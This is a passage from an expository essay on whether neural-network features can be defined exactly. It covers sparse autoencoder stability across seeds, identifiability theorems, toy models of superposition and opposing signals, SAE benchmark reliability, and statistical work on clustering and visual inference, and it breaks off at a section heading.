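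The rows aren't fully comparable, because Paulo and Belrose's rule is stricter and the models differ. An embedding model has to fit a whole text into one vector, while the other studies looked inside language models at individual words or parts of words. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions still need testing in language models.

The recovery principle also predicts that rare latents should be the unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues' frequencies fit this prediction, as does Peng and colleagues' finding that more common latents are more likely to persist. Paulo and Belrose found that the most active latents had counterparts in every autoencoder and the least active had none. But a significant number of their unmatched latents were active more often than latents that matched in every autoencoder, which the principle doesn't explain.

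Researchers disagree about which latents are basic. Leask and colleagues wrote the latents of a large autoencoder as sums of entries that resemble the latents of a small one. Peng and colleagues did the reverse. One of their 4,096-latent autoencoders had a latent that responded both to mathematical transforms and to a question about Autobots, the robots in the *Transformers* films. They wrote its direction as a mixture of separate latents from the largest autoencoder. Neither result can settle which latents are basic, because one can build either set of latents from the other, as with "tree" and "sidewalktree".

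If the molecule account is right and the latents in Leask and colleagues' large autoencoder share components, then allowing more active latents should reduce the sharing, and a meta-SAE should explain much less than 55% of the variance. Peng and colleagues have a little evidence for this. The median cosine between directions for different word beginnings was 0.144 in their autoencoder with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. The larger one again allowed more active latents, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of sparsity.

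### Why data alone can't choose the factors

Two theoretical results help explain what kind of uniqueness is possible. The first comes from research on disentanglement, which tries to learn, without labels, a separate number for each independent factor behind the data, such as the brightness of the sky and the size of a plane. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this is impossible without further assumptions.

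Let z₁ be the brightness and z₂ the size, and suppose both are independent and follow a normal curve with a mean of zero and a variance of one. Now define two new factors:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The variables u and v each have a mean of zero and a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and because they are jointly normal, they are independent. So u and v have exactly the same distribution as z₁ and z₂, although each mixes brightness with size. If one program draws photographs from z₁ and z₂, another can take u and v, recover z₁ = (u + v)/√2 and z₂ = (u − v)/√2, and draw the same photographs with the same frequencies, so nobody can tell from the photographs alone which program made them.

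The theorem covers two or more independent factors, as long as they have a probability density. If the factors aren't normally distributed, one can convert each to a normal distribution, mix them, and convert back. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the result holds even with infinitely many examples.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the factors. Method and strength of regularization together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the runs that separated the factors well without using labels.

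Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem is consistent with this because it assumes sparsity, which is the kind of further assumption Locatello and colleagues say is necessary. A photograph with sky at strength 2 and no wheel has the strengths (2, 0). Mixing the axes as above gives (1.41, 1.41), which needs two active features instead of one, so a preference for few active features selects the original axes. The impossibility theorem also doesn't strictly apply here, since a strength that is exactly zero on most inputs has no probability density. But the features selected this way are the network's own only if the network actually combines its features sparsely.

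### When two observers must agree

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two observers with different internal concepts are bound to agree. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. (Wentworth and Lorell call these latents, but they are not an autoencoder's latents.) Alice's variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

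- Mediation: once one knows the variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: one can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. One can determine the temperature from any large enough portion of the gas, which satisfies redundancy. Given the temperature, the details of one portion give no further information about those of a distant portion, which satisfies mediation. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph satisfies redundancy, because one can read it from any of several small patches.

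Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is natural, she can work it out from any variable of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Intuitively, Bob's variable must capture everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, and redundancy means that Alice's variable is part of what they have in common. Conversely, if Alice can work out her variable from any variable of Bob's that satisfies mediation, then hers satisfies redundancy. X₁ and X₂ each satisfy mediation, so Bob could choose either one, and Alice must be able to work out her variable from each alone. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

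Natural variables offer an attractive explanation of why people and networks might share concepts such as "sky", but they don't always exist. Suppose each of two patches in a photograph is either blue or not, all four combinations occur, and the patches match 90% of the time. Any variable that can be worked out with certainty from either patch alone must then be the same for every photograph. Such a variable can't explain why the patches usually match, so no variable meets both conditions exactly.

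The theorem also doesn't specify which axes to use. If the pair (z₁, z₂) is natural, so is (u, v), because each pair determines the other. Two observers would agree on the information but could divide it into different features.

### Unique but hard to find, or not unique

Something similar may explain part of the disagreement between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, combining eight at a time. They gave 80 of the features unrelated directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. They also consistently found the region that contained the other 20, but the individual directions reappeared only about 25% of the time. Placing 20 directions in one plane violates the independence condition in Peng and colleagues' theorem.

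Real unstable latents show a weaker version of this pattern. The main directions of the unstable group in one GPT-2 autoencoder also described the unstable groups in the others well. But by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable groups spread over about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. That is far more than the two dimensions of a plane, and the researchers don't claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

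The artificial case had definite features to find, even though some latents were unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the 20 features by clustering examples in which only one unstable latent was active. Paulo and Belrose's explanation is also compatible with a unique list. They attribute the disagreement to the loss having many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. Training could then stop at a different imperfect list each time even if one list were best. Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion words or parts of words, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. This doesn't settle whether a unique list exists, because an autoencoder stuck in a local optimum would stay there despite longer training.

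Measuring how agreement between autoencoders changes with their quality would distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would train many autoencoders with the same size and sparsity but different seeds, and rank them by how accurately they rebuild new activations. If there is one best list of features that is hard to find, the most accurate autoencoders should agree with one another more than the rest do, and the disagreement should shrink towards zero as the error approaches its minimum. If several lists are equally good, the most accurate autoencoders should still disagree.

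SAE stitching could provide a second check. Where two autoencoders differ, researchers would move the better one's latents into the other, remove the ones they replace, and train a little longer. If the first explanation is right, the error should fall and the new latents should stay, whereas if the second is right, the swap should leave the error unchanged. Researchers should compare whole groups of latents as well as single ones, since two autoencoders might represent the same plane with different axes. In that case the plane would be a better candidate for the feature than any direction in it.

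Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 autoencoders would be enough for the first comparison, and another of their experiments also bears on it. They pooled latents from several autoencoders, built new autoencoders from the latents that reappeared most often, and trained these briefly. The new autoencoders were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, whereas those built from the least reproducible latents were much worse. This favours a common core of features. But the brief training also made some latents less reproducible, which suggests that the remaining accuracy comes from directions that vary between seeds.

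Each comparison has to keep sparsity fixed. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 80, the variance explained rose from 86.2% to 90.2%, but so did the unstable share, from 5.3% to 11.8%. Pooling those autoencoders would suggest that better ones agree less, when the difference might come only from the looser limit on active latents. Repeating the comparison at several limits would also test Peng and colleagues' view that one limit is right, because if so, agreement among the most accurate autoencoders should be highest near that limit.

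## Whether exact definitions in toy models carry over to real data

A researcher who builds a toy model lists its features before training it, so questions about those features have exact answers. Nobody has such a list for a real network to compare an autoencoder's latents with. The toy model's answers are exact because the researcher decided what the features are, and someone still has to show that real photographs contain anything of the same kind.

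### Features as entries in a list

Elhage and colleagues used artificial inputs to test whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Each input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and each number is a feature by stipulation. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n numbers into a smaller number of units, m, and tries to restore them:

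h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction for feature i, and b is a list of constants. Training minimizes the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)² over all features and inputs, where the importance Iᵢ sets how much errors on feature i count.

A case with one unit and two equally important features shows why sparsity matters. Suppose each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S. The network could use the unit only for x₁ and always output the average, p/2, for x₂. Its average squared error would then be the variance of x₂, which is p/3 − p²/4. Or the features could share the unit, with x₁ stored as a positive number and x₂ as a negative one, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The ReLU then restores either feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When both occur, both restored values are too low by the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which makes the average squared error over all inputs p²/3. Sharing therefore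 gives a lower error when p is below 4/7. If each feature is active on a tenth of inputs, the error is 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without it, but if both are always active, it is 0.333 with sharing and 0.083 without it.

Elhage and colleagues' trained networks behaved much the same way. One experiment used 20 features and five units, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. A network without the final ReLU represented only the five most important features, as did a network with the ReLU when the features were always active. As the features became sparser, the network with the ReLU represented more of them, at first in opposite pairs like the one above, then in other arrangements. The length of column i shows whether the network represents feature i, and the column's overlap with the others shows whether the feature has a dimension to itself.

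These measurements require the list of features. The list is also part of the training objective, which penalizes errors on each feature separately. A CIFAR-10 classifier's objective refers only to the ten classes, so it doesn't specify sky as a feature. The link to real images is an analogy, in which an entry on the list might stand for a curve detector or a floppy-ear detector in an imagined larger network that has a neuron for every feature. The experiment shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

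### Wheels and headlights as vectors

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, start from a problem closer to real photographs. They wanted to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks improves accuracy even when the networks differ only in their random seeds. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart to CIFAR-10, ten networks of one type had an average accuracy of 76.4%, while their combined output reached 81.1%. Their explanation is that most images contain several clues, each enough to classify the image, and that different networks come to rely on different clues. For example, one can recognize a car by its wheels, headlights or windows.

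To prove that this could work, they turn the clues into vectors. In the simplest version, cars have the features v₁ ("wheel") and v₂ ("headlight"), and a second class, such as cats, has v₃ and v₄. All four vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Both car features appear at full strength in 80% of the cars, while 10% have only the wheel and 10% only the headlight. Every car also contains one of the cat features at a strength of 0.1, since a headlight can look a little like a cat's eye. The full version has many classes, divides each input into patches and adds noise.

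A network trained on such data quickly learns one feature for each class, say "wheel" for cars. That feature is enough to classify 90% of the cars, which then barely affect training. The network memorizes the other 10% by their noise instead of learning "headlight", so it gets every training image right but only 90% of new ones. A network with different starting weights may learn "headlight" instead, and an average over enough networks uses both features. For a two-layer network, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a single network's error is close to μ/2, where μ depends on the data, and that the average's error is at most μ/100.

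The researchers also looked for clues in real images. Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that a network relies on, differed between ten networks given the same car images. The researchers also trained new networks on only an eighth of the channels from an intermediate layer. For one type of network, the accuracy of single networks on CIFAR-100 fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, while the accuracy of their averaged outputs fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%.

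These results make it quite likely that real images contain several sufficient clues, but they don't show that each clue is a single vector that stays the same from picture to picture. A wheel looks very different from the side than from the front. The link between features and classes is also assumed. In the simple model, "wheel" belongs to one class and appears only faintly in the other, whereas in Rosenfeld and Risteski's experiments on CIFAR-10, wheels matter because cars and trucks both have them. These properties are incompatible, though each treatment suits its own question.

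### The sky feature as an opposing signal

Rosenfeld and Risteski define a feature exactly in the theoretical part of their paper, but decline to define one for real photographs, which they sort by eye. In the theoretical part, each input consists of a vector x, which carries ordinary, useful information, and a vector xₒ, the opposing signal. The opposing signal is zero on most inputs. On a small share of them, it is large and points in either of two opposite directions with equal probability. An outlier is an input on which xₒ is not zero, so the definition needs no cutoff.

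The network has two layers and no ReLU. It computes c(bᵀx + bₒᵀxₒ) and has to match the target

y = βᵀx + (the sum of the absolute values in xₒ)/√d,

where d is the number of entries in xₒ. The signal raises the target whichever way it points. A linear network can't compute an absolute value, so using the signal helps one group of outliers and harms the other. Suppose xₒ is a single number, either 20 or −20, and therefore adds 20 to the target in both cases. If the network ignores it and gets everything else right, its squared error is 400 on each group. If it gives the signal a total weight of 0.1, it adds 2 for one group and −2 for the other. The squared errors are then 18² = 324 and 22² = 484, and their average rises to 404. The best weight is zero.

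However, c multiplies both parts of the input. As the network learns the useful part, c grows, so a small change in bₒ has a larger effect on the output. Sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss at the current weights, measures this sensitivity. Rosenfeld and Risteski prove two theorems about sharpness, assuming a sufficiently strong signal and infinitely small training steps. In these theorems, α measures the strength of the signal, and ‖β‖ is the length of the vector of weights that the useful part requires.

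- **Initial decrease:** sharpness starts between α and 3α, then falls roughly exponentially as the network learns to ignore the signal.
- **Progressive sharpening:** sharpness then rises to at least (5/8)‖β‖α.

If ‖β‖ is 16, for example, sharpness reaches at least 10α. Gradient descent becomes unstable when its step size exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, so the threshold here is at most 0.2/α. Above that threshold, bₒ swings back and forth across zero by growing amounts, and the losses on the two groups of outliers rise and fall in turn. Rosenfeld and Risteski did not formally prove this last stage, but observed it in simulations and in a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

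The model also suggests that sharpness should move towards the early layers during training, because bₒ is in the first layer. In a ResNet-18, Rosenfeld and Risteski found sharpness almost entirely in the first convolutional layer after the first few steps. The same shift happened more slowly in a VGG-11.

The toy model gives a network no reason to use the sky, because the best weight for the sky's signal is zero. In real images, the sky is partly useful. A network that can't yet tell planes from birds benefits from guessing "plane" when it sees a blue background. Rosenfeld and Risteski acknowledge this gap, think that filling it would take a somewhat more complex model, and call their analysis an early investigation.

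### A block of sky colour

Rosenfeld and Risteski's most direct test on a real network used a single artificial image, a plain block of sky colour, so that nothing else in the image could affect the response. They tracked a ResNet-18's response to it while training the network on CIFAR-10. They expected the network's predictions to quickly reach a balance between planes and other things found in the sky, and its response to the colour to keep growing stronger. They then expected the predictions to overshoot that balance in alternating directions.

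The results fitted this description well. The length of the network's activation vector for the block grew rapidly at first. Then the network's class probabilities began to swing, mainly between "plane" and the rest, with some movement in "ship". The vector slowly shrank as the network came to rely on other clues. Rosenfeld and Risteski report similar results for many other inputs and for a second type of network.

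They also trained the second network with very small steps, which should prevent the swings. The vectors for opposing signals then kept growing instead of shrinking. This is the most convincing evidence because the experiment changes only the supposed cause.

The experiment supports the informal account more than it supports the theorems, which are about a linear network and a signal with no use. It also makes "sky" exact by replacing it with a uniform block of a given blue. A painted wall could supply the same block, and real skies have haze and clouds, so this definition doesn't make the bird in the haze any easier to classify.

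### Features as gradients

Deep learning theorists have another exact definition, which doesn't require a list. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) contrast it with the definitions used in mechanistic interpretability, which they say generally lack a precise mathematical form.

The definition uses the neural tangent kernel. Take one output of a network, such as its score for "plane", and write it as f(x; θ), where θ contains all the weights. The gradient ∇f(x; θ) has one entry for each weight and gives the rate at which the score for photograph x changes with that weight. The kernel compares two photographs by multiplying matching entries of their gradients and adding the products:

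K(x, x′; θ) = ⟨∇f(x; θ), ∇f(x′; θ)⟩.

If the kernel's value for two photographs is large and positive, a small training step that raises the score for one also raises it for the other. A plane and a bird against the same blue sky presumably have a large value early in training, so a step that helps with one would harm the other. Under this definition, the gradients are the network's features, and a network learns features when its kernel changes during training.

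This definition requires no judgement, but as Kunin and colleagues say, it offers limited interpretability. It measures how similar any two photographs are but doesn't identify what they have in common. The kernel can also change when a network has learned nothing new in the ordinary sense. For the network f = cbx, with one input x and weights b and c, the kernel is (b² + c²)xx′. If training raises both weights from 1 to 2, the kernel changes from 2xx′ to 8xx′, but the network still responds only to x.

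Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether the gradients of an untrained network could serve as a fixed set of features. They trained models that learned only how to weight these gradients, and compared them with ordinary networks on CIFAR-10.

| Model | One model | Average of ten | Ten trained jointly as a sum | Average distilled into one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gradients (one type) | 66.7% (best of ten) | 70.5% | 72.9% | 66.0% |
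| Ordinary network (ResNet-28-2) | 95.2% | 96.3% | 95.0% | 96.2% |

With fixed gradients, training the ten models jointly beat averaging them, and a single model could not learn to match their combined performance. Both results were reversed in ordinary networks. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that real networks learn their features rather than merely selecting them from a prescribed set. Describing those features therefore requires following the kernel as it changes during training, not just examining it at the start.

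A related quantity, the average gradient outer product, is easier to interpret. It uses the rate at which the score changes with each pixel value, rather than with each weight. For a CIFAR-10 photograph this gives 3,072 numbers, and multiplying every pair of them produces a table with 3,072 rows and columns. Averaging these tables over the dataset gives a table whose main directions are the pixel patterns to which the score is most sensitive. Suppose there are only two pixels, and the gradient is (1, 1) on half the images and (−1, −1) on the others. The average gradient is zero, but every image gives a table of four ones, so the average table still has (1, 1) as its main direction.

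Researchers can compute this table for a real network, and each of its directions is an image they can look at. The table suits properties that always involve the same pixels, such as brightness along the top edge. But a wheel can appear anywhere in a photograph, so its effect is spread over many directions.

Kunin and colleagues mention work that connects the average gradient outer product with the wave-shaped features that networks learn in clock arithmetic. In their own experiment on that task, they built the input from three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and a two-layer network learned the waves in that order. These features are exact and easy to understand, but again the researchers had put them in the input themselves.

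### Looking for features that are already known

Artificial data can also show whether a method finds the features it should. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active in each vector. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these vectors and gave each the correct number of latents and the correct number of active ones.

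When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained roughly 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, one of the three, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues then made some features far more common than others, as they seem to be in real networks. All four now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

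An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features. This is consistent with Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, which covers only dictionaries that rebuild every vector exactly. TopK found nearly all the right features when they were equally common, so there was a right answer to find. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle would also predict the success with common features.

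The test is unusually hard in one respect, which is how much the active features interfere with each other. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in absolute value, so 19 other active features shift a reading of about 1 by roughly 0.1 × √19 = 0.44. With 160 random directions active in a layer of 2,304 dimensions, the shift would be about 0.26. Picking out the right features might therefore be easier for an encoder in a real language model.

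*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 features active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies in which, for example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. The paper recommends autoencoders with 4,096 latents, because real language models presumably have more features than any autoencoder has latents.

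Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best. The score, F1, is 1 for a perfect detector and is high only if the latent is active on most inputs that have the feature and on few that don't. Matryoshka autoencoders scored highest, at about 0.88, but reconstructed the activations poorly. Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the activations contained most of the information the latents missed.

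Another kind, called matching pursuit, chooses its latents one at a time to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. It reconstructed the activations best, but its latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while the match got worse, seemingly because it used accidental overlaps between directions. In this case, selecting the autoencoder with the lowest error would have meant getting worse features.

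### Whether failure on artificial data matters

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a "lower-bound test". In the artificial data, features are directions whose contributions add up, as sparse autoencoders assume, so a method that fails on this data is unlikely to work on a real language model, where the assumption may not hold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that autoencoders fail even when the assumption is right, although people often explain their failures on real models by saying that it may be wrong.

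This is a good answer to someone who dismisses the tests just for being artificial, but it isn't conclusive. It assumes that the artificial data is no harder than real data in other respects, which nobody knows. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their directions are about as crowded as a billion features would be in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If a model that size has far fewer features, their test may be harder than the real task. They acknowledge that they don't know the right number of features, the right correlations or the right depth of hierarchy.

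Such settings can matter a lot, as TopK's fall from 99.9% to 43% shows. The benchmark does reproduce several problems that researchers had seen with language models, such as autoencoders doing worse than supervised classifiers. This gives some reason to think the artificial data are hard in the same ways as real data.

A single counterexample, however artificial, refutes the claim that good reconstruction guarantees the right features. The realism of the data matters much more for predicting how a given autoencoder will do on a real network, whether its benchmark results are good or bad. Every feature in the benchmark is a single direction, so an autoencoder with a perfect score could still fail on something like the circle of weekdays.

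### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations there is no list to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with ones they had partly prevented from learning. Their main experiments used a layer of Gemma-2-2B and autoencoders with 73,728 latents. They imposed three restrictions, each on a separate set of autoencoders:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions keep their random starting values.
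- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent keep their random starting values, though the thresholds can change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

On several tests, these versions did about as well as fully trained autoencoders, which suggests that an autoencoder can score well without having learned the model's features. In one test, a language model writes a description of a latent, then uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. In another, a classifier has to recognize a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, from one latent. The version with a frozen decoder and the fully trained one both scored 0.70.

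The fully frozen versions did worse on other measures. In one comparison, the trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variance and the soft-frozen one 79%, but the versions with a frozen decoder or encoder explained only 58% and 60%. Another test changes one fact in the model, such as which country Paris is in, while trying to leave other facts unchanged. The frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on this test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after full training, while the soft-frozen version matched or beat the trained one.

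The claim that the baselines match trained autoencoders is mostly true of the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so one that starts perpendicular to a true feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. That is a lot of learning, although the feature would still count as missed under the 0.7 threshold that Paulo and Belrose used to compare seeds.

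The frozen decoder's result on the one-latent test casts more doubt on the test itself because, as Korznikov and colleagues point out, some of the tens of thousands of latents will fit a concept by chance. They present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Two autoencoders may also get similar scores because a test is too imprecise to separate them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection. In one check, Chanin repeated each test five times on the same published autoencoder with different random seeds. For the one-latent test, scores from two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues report 0.69 for their baseline and 0.72 for the trained autoencoder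 on this kind of test, a gap too small for a single run of each to establish. They used three seeds at one sparsity level, so the comparison there is more informative, but only one seed at the others.

Two of the tests had a much more serious problem than imprecision. Spurious Correlation Removal measures how well switching off latents removes a misleading association, such as the one between gender and profession. Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether switching off latents disrupts recognition of one category without affecting similar ones. When Chanin switched off 500 latents, scores on both tests fell during training, as though training made the autoencoders worse.

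Chanin then used the artificial data from SynthSAEBench to compare scores with true quality for 35 trained autoencoders and a perfect one made from the true features. The perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the trained ones on Spurious Correlation Removal at its standard setting. With 500 latents switched off, scores on that test had a rank correlation of −0.64 with true quality. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

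Tests of whether a few latents can identify a concept did better. Their scores had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with true quality for features that the autoencoders were wide enough to cover at least partly. But when the test used 16 latents to detect a single feature, almost every trained autoencoder was more than 99% accurate, even though the average cosine between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An autoencoder can therefore score almost perfectly even if its features are only roughly right, which supports Korznikov and colleagues' criticism.

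Chanin could not check the description test in this way, although it comes closest to measuring whether a latent stands for "sky". The artificial features are numbered directions and have no meaning that could be described in words. Researchers can establish that a latent matches feature 1,347, but a person or a language model has to look at real examples to find out whether "sky" is the right name for a latent.

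## What statistics says about judging data by eye

Statisticians faced the problem of judging data by eye long before researchers examined neural networks. They have good arguments for looking at data and a method for testing what a viewer claims to see.

### Four datasets with the same summary

In 1973, the statistician Frank Anscombe published four small datasets, each with 11 pairs of x and y values. In all four, x has a mean of 9, and y has a mean of 7.50 and a standard deviation of 2.03. The correlation between x and y is 0.82, and the best-fitting straight line is y = 3 + 0.5x. But the four sets of values, reprinted in Futility Closet (2021), look nothing alike when plotted.

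| Dataset | Shape | How well the shared line fits |
|---|---|---|
| I | Points scattered loosely around a rising line | Reasonably well |
| II | A smooth arch that peaks at x = 11 | It is 1.9 too high at both ends |
| III | Ten points almost exactly on a line, and one far above it | Without the odd point, the slope would be about 0.35 |
| IV | Ten points at x = 8, and one at x = 19 | The single point at x = 19 determines the slope |

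According to the Swiss university EPFL, Anscombe wanted to counter the impression that "numerical calculations are exact, but graphs are rough". He designed these datasets to make that point, and real data are seldom so clear. But averages hide differences in real data too. For example, an image classifier's average loss can stay almost level while its losses on planes and birds against blue sky swing in opposite directions.

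### Finding what nobody thought to test

The statistician John Tukey championed exploratory data analysis, which means searching data for structure, mostly with plots, without deciding beforehand what to look for. With a conventional test, an analyst can only check for something that someone has already thought of. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) uses the term "missed discovery" for the resulting danger that an analyst doesn't know there is something to find.

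One of their examples is a record of the tips left by 244 dining parties. A histogram with bars 10 cents wide has peaks at whole and half dollars, presumably because people round. Comparing only average tips would miss this. In 1985, Tukey and a co-author tried to describe scatterplots by measurable properties, and other researchers revived the idea in 2005 with a list that includes how clumpy or stringy the points are. Buja and colleagues consider such lists worthwhile but doubt that any could be complete. *exploratory data analysis and confirmatory data analysis are the same thing* (2025), a blog post, calls the general direction of Tukey's work extremely fruitful but says many of his actual plots are best forgotten.

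But people also see structure in noise. Buja and colleagues show this with the activity of 3,571 genes in 72 patients with three types of leukaemia. A program searched for the two-dimensional view of the data that best separated the types. When the researchers shuffled the patients' diagnoses and repeated the search, most of the plots also showed separate groups. With so many genes and so few patients, the program could nearly always find a view that separated the groups. The true diagnoses gave the clearest separation, so the difference between the types is probably real, but the plot alone would have been poor evidence for it.

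### "Cluster" has no agreed definition either

Sorting photographs into groups such as "sky" and "wheels" is a form of clustering, which statisticians usually do with an algorithm. "Cluster", like "feature" in interpretability research, has no agreed definition. Hennig (2015) makes this point in *What are the true clusters?* and observes that most papers proposing a new clustering method never define the "true clusters" it is supposed to find.

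Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, tried to say what any clustering method should do. The method receives the distances between all pairs of items and divides the items into groups. Kleinberg proposed three conditions:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the groups unchanged.
- Richness: for every possible way of grouping the items, some set of distances produces it.
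- Consistency: if no distance within a group grows and no distance between groups shrinks, the groups stay the same.

Each sounds reasonable, but no method can meet all three. Three photographs are enough to prove this. By richness, some distances, say 1, 2 and 3, make the method put each photograph in its own group, and others, say 1, 1 and 1, make it put all three together. Tripling the second set gives 3, 3 and 3, and by scale invariance the photographs must still form one group. But increasing the first two distances in the first set and leaving the third alone also gives 3, 3 and 3. Since the first set put each photograph in its own group, consistency requires three groups here too, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any number of items above one.

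A method can meet any two of the conditions. For example, a method can repeatedly merge the two groups whose nearest members are closest together. It violates only richness if it stops when ten groups remain, and only scale invariance if it stops once that distance exceeds a fixed limit.

Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, attribute the result to how Kleinberg stated the conditions, particularly consistency. Suppose the items form six groups, and someone moves the groups apart so that they form three widely separated pairs. No distance within a group has grown and none between groups has shrunk, so the six-group description is no worse than before, but a three-group description may now be better.

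Ackerman and Ben-David therefore apply the conditions to a score that rates a given grouping, instead of to a method that picks one. Consistency then requires only that shrinking distances within groups and stretching distances between them never worsens the original grouping's score, though other groupings may improve more. One score that meets all three revised conditions uses a central item for each group. It is the average, over all items, of the distance to the nearest centre divided by the distance to the second nearest, and lower is better. An item 1 unit from its own centre and 4 from the next has a ratio of 0.25. Multiplying all distances by ten does not change the score.

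This convincingly answers the claim that clustering is impossible to formalize, but it doesn't identify the right clusters, because several different scores meet the conditions. Another of their scores favours groups whose members form a chain of close neighbours. Under that score, a ring of points around a central ball could count as two good clusters, although points on opposite sides of the ring are farther apart than any point is from the ball. Ackerman and Ben-David also had no definition of clustering to check their conditions against, so they used clear examples of what should and shouldn't count. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (2026) avoids the contradiction in another way, with methods that return a hierarchy of groups within groups and so don't have to choose between three groups and six.

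### Clusters for a purpose

Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, argue that nobody can judge a clustering without knowing what the user wants to do with it. Hennig agrees and gives examples. If an image database shows users one picture to represent each group, every picture in the group should resemble it. A biologist identifying species needs a different kind of group, because members of one species can differ greatly in size and live far apart.

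Even knowing how the data were generated may not settle the number of clusters. Hennig describes artificial data drawn from five bell-shaped distributions, two of which have the same centre, so the data have only four peaks. Whether these count as five clusters depends on the application. Hennig also notes that most clustering methods implicitly define the true grouping as whichever one optimizes the method's objective. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder's penalty partly determines which features it finds.

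Hennig doesn't think any of this makes clustering arbitrary. He thinks researchers should say which properties their clusters need, and that a formal definition is valuable because it makes the aim clear and allows fair comparisons between methods. Rosenfeld and Risteski wanted to explain swings in the loss, so for them a good group contains examples whose losses move together. Someone organizing a photo archive might reasonably group the same pictures differently.

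### The lineup protocol

Choosing a purpose doesn't prevent people from seeing patterns in noise. Buja and colleagues propose a test for that, modelled on a police lineup. They illustrate it with housing costs and climate in US cities:

1. State what the data would be like without a pattern. Here, housing costs would have nothing to do with climate.
2. Make 19 datasets of that kind by shuffling the housing costs among the cities.
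3. Plot all 20 datasets in the same way, with the real one in a random position.
4. Ask someone who has never seen the real plot which of the 20 is most different.

If housing costs are unrelated to climate, the real plot is effectively another shuffled one, and the viewer has a 1 in 20 (0.05) chance of picking it. This holds whatever the viewer is looking for, so nobody has to define the pattern in advance, and the viewer can pick a plot because it "feels different" without knowing why. The test still improves on Justice Stewart's "I know it when I see it", because the viewer can turn out to be wrong.

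A viewer can take the test only once with the same data, because anyone who has seen the real plot may recognize it. Buja and colleagues also suggest a way to measure how prone someone is to see patterns in noise, which they call the Rorschach protocol, after the inkblot test. The viewer looks at a series of plots of shuffled data, without knowing whether the real plot is among them, and reports any structure they see.

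### Combining several viewers

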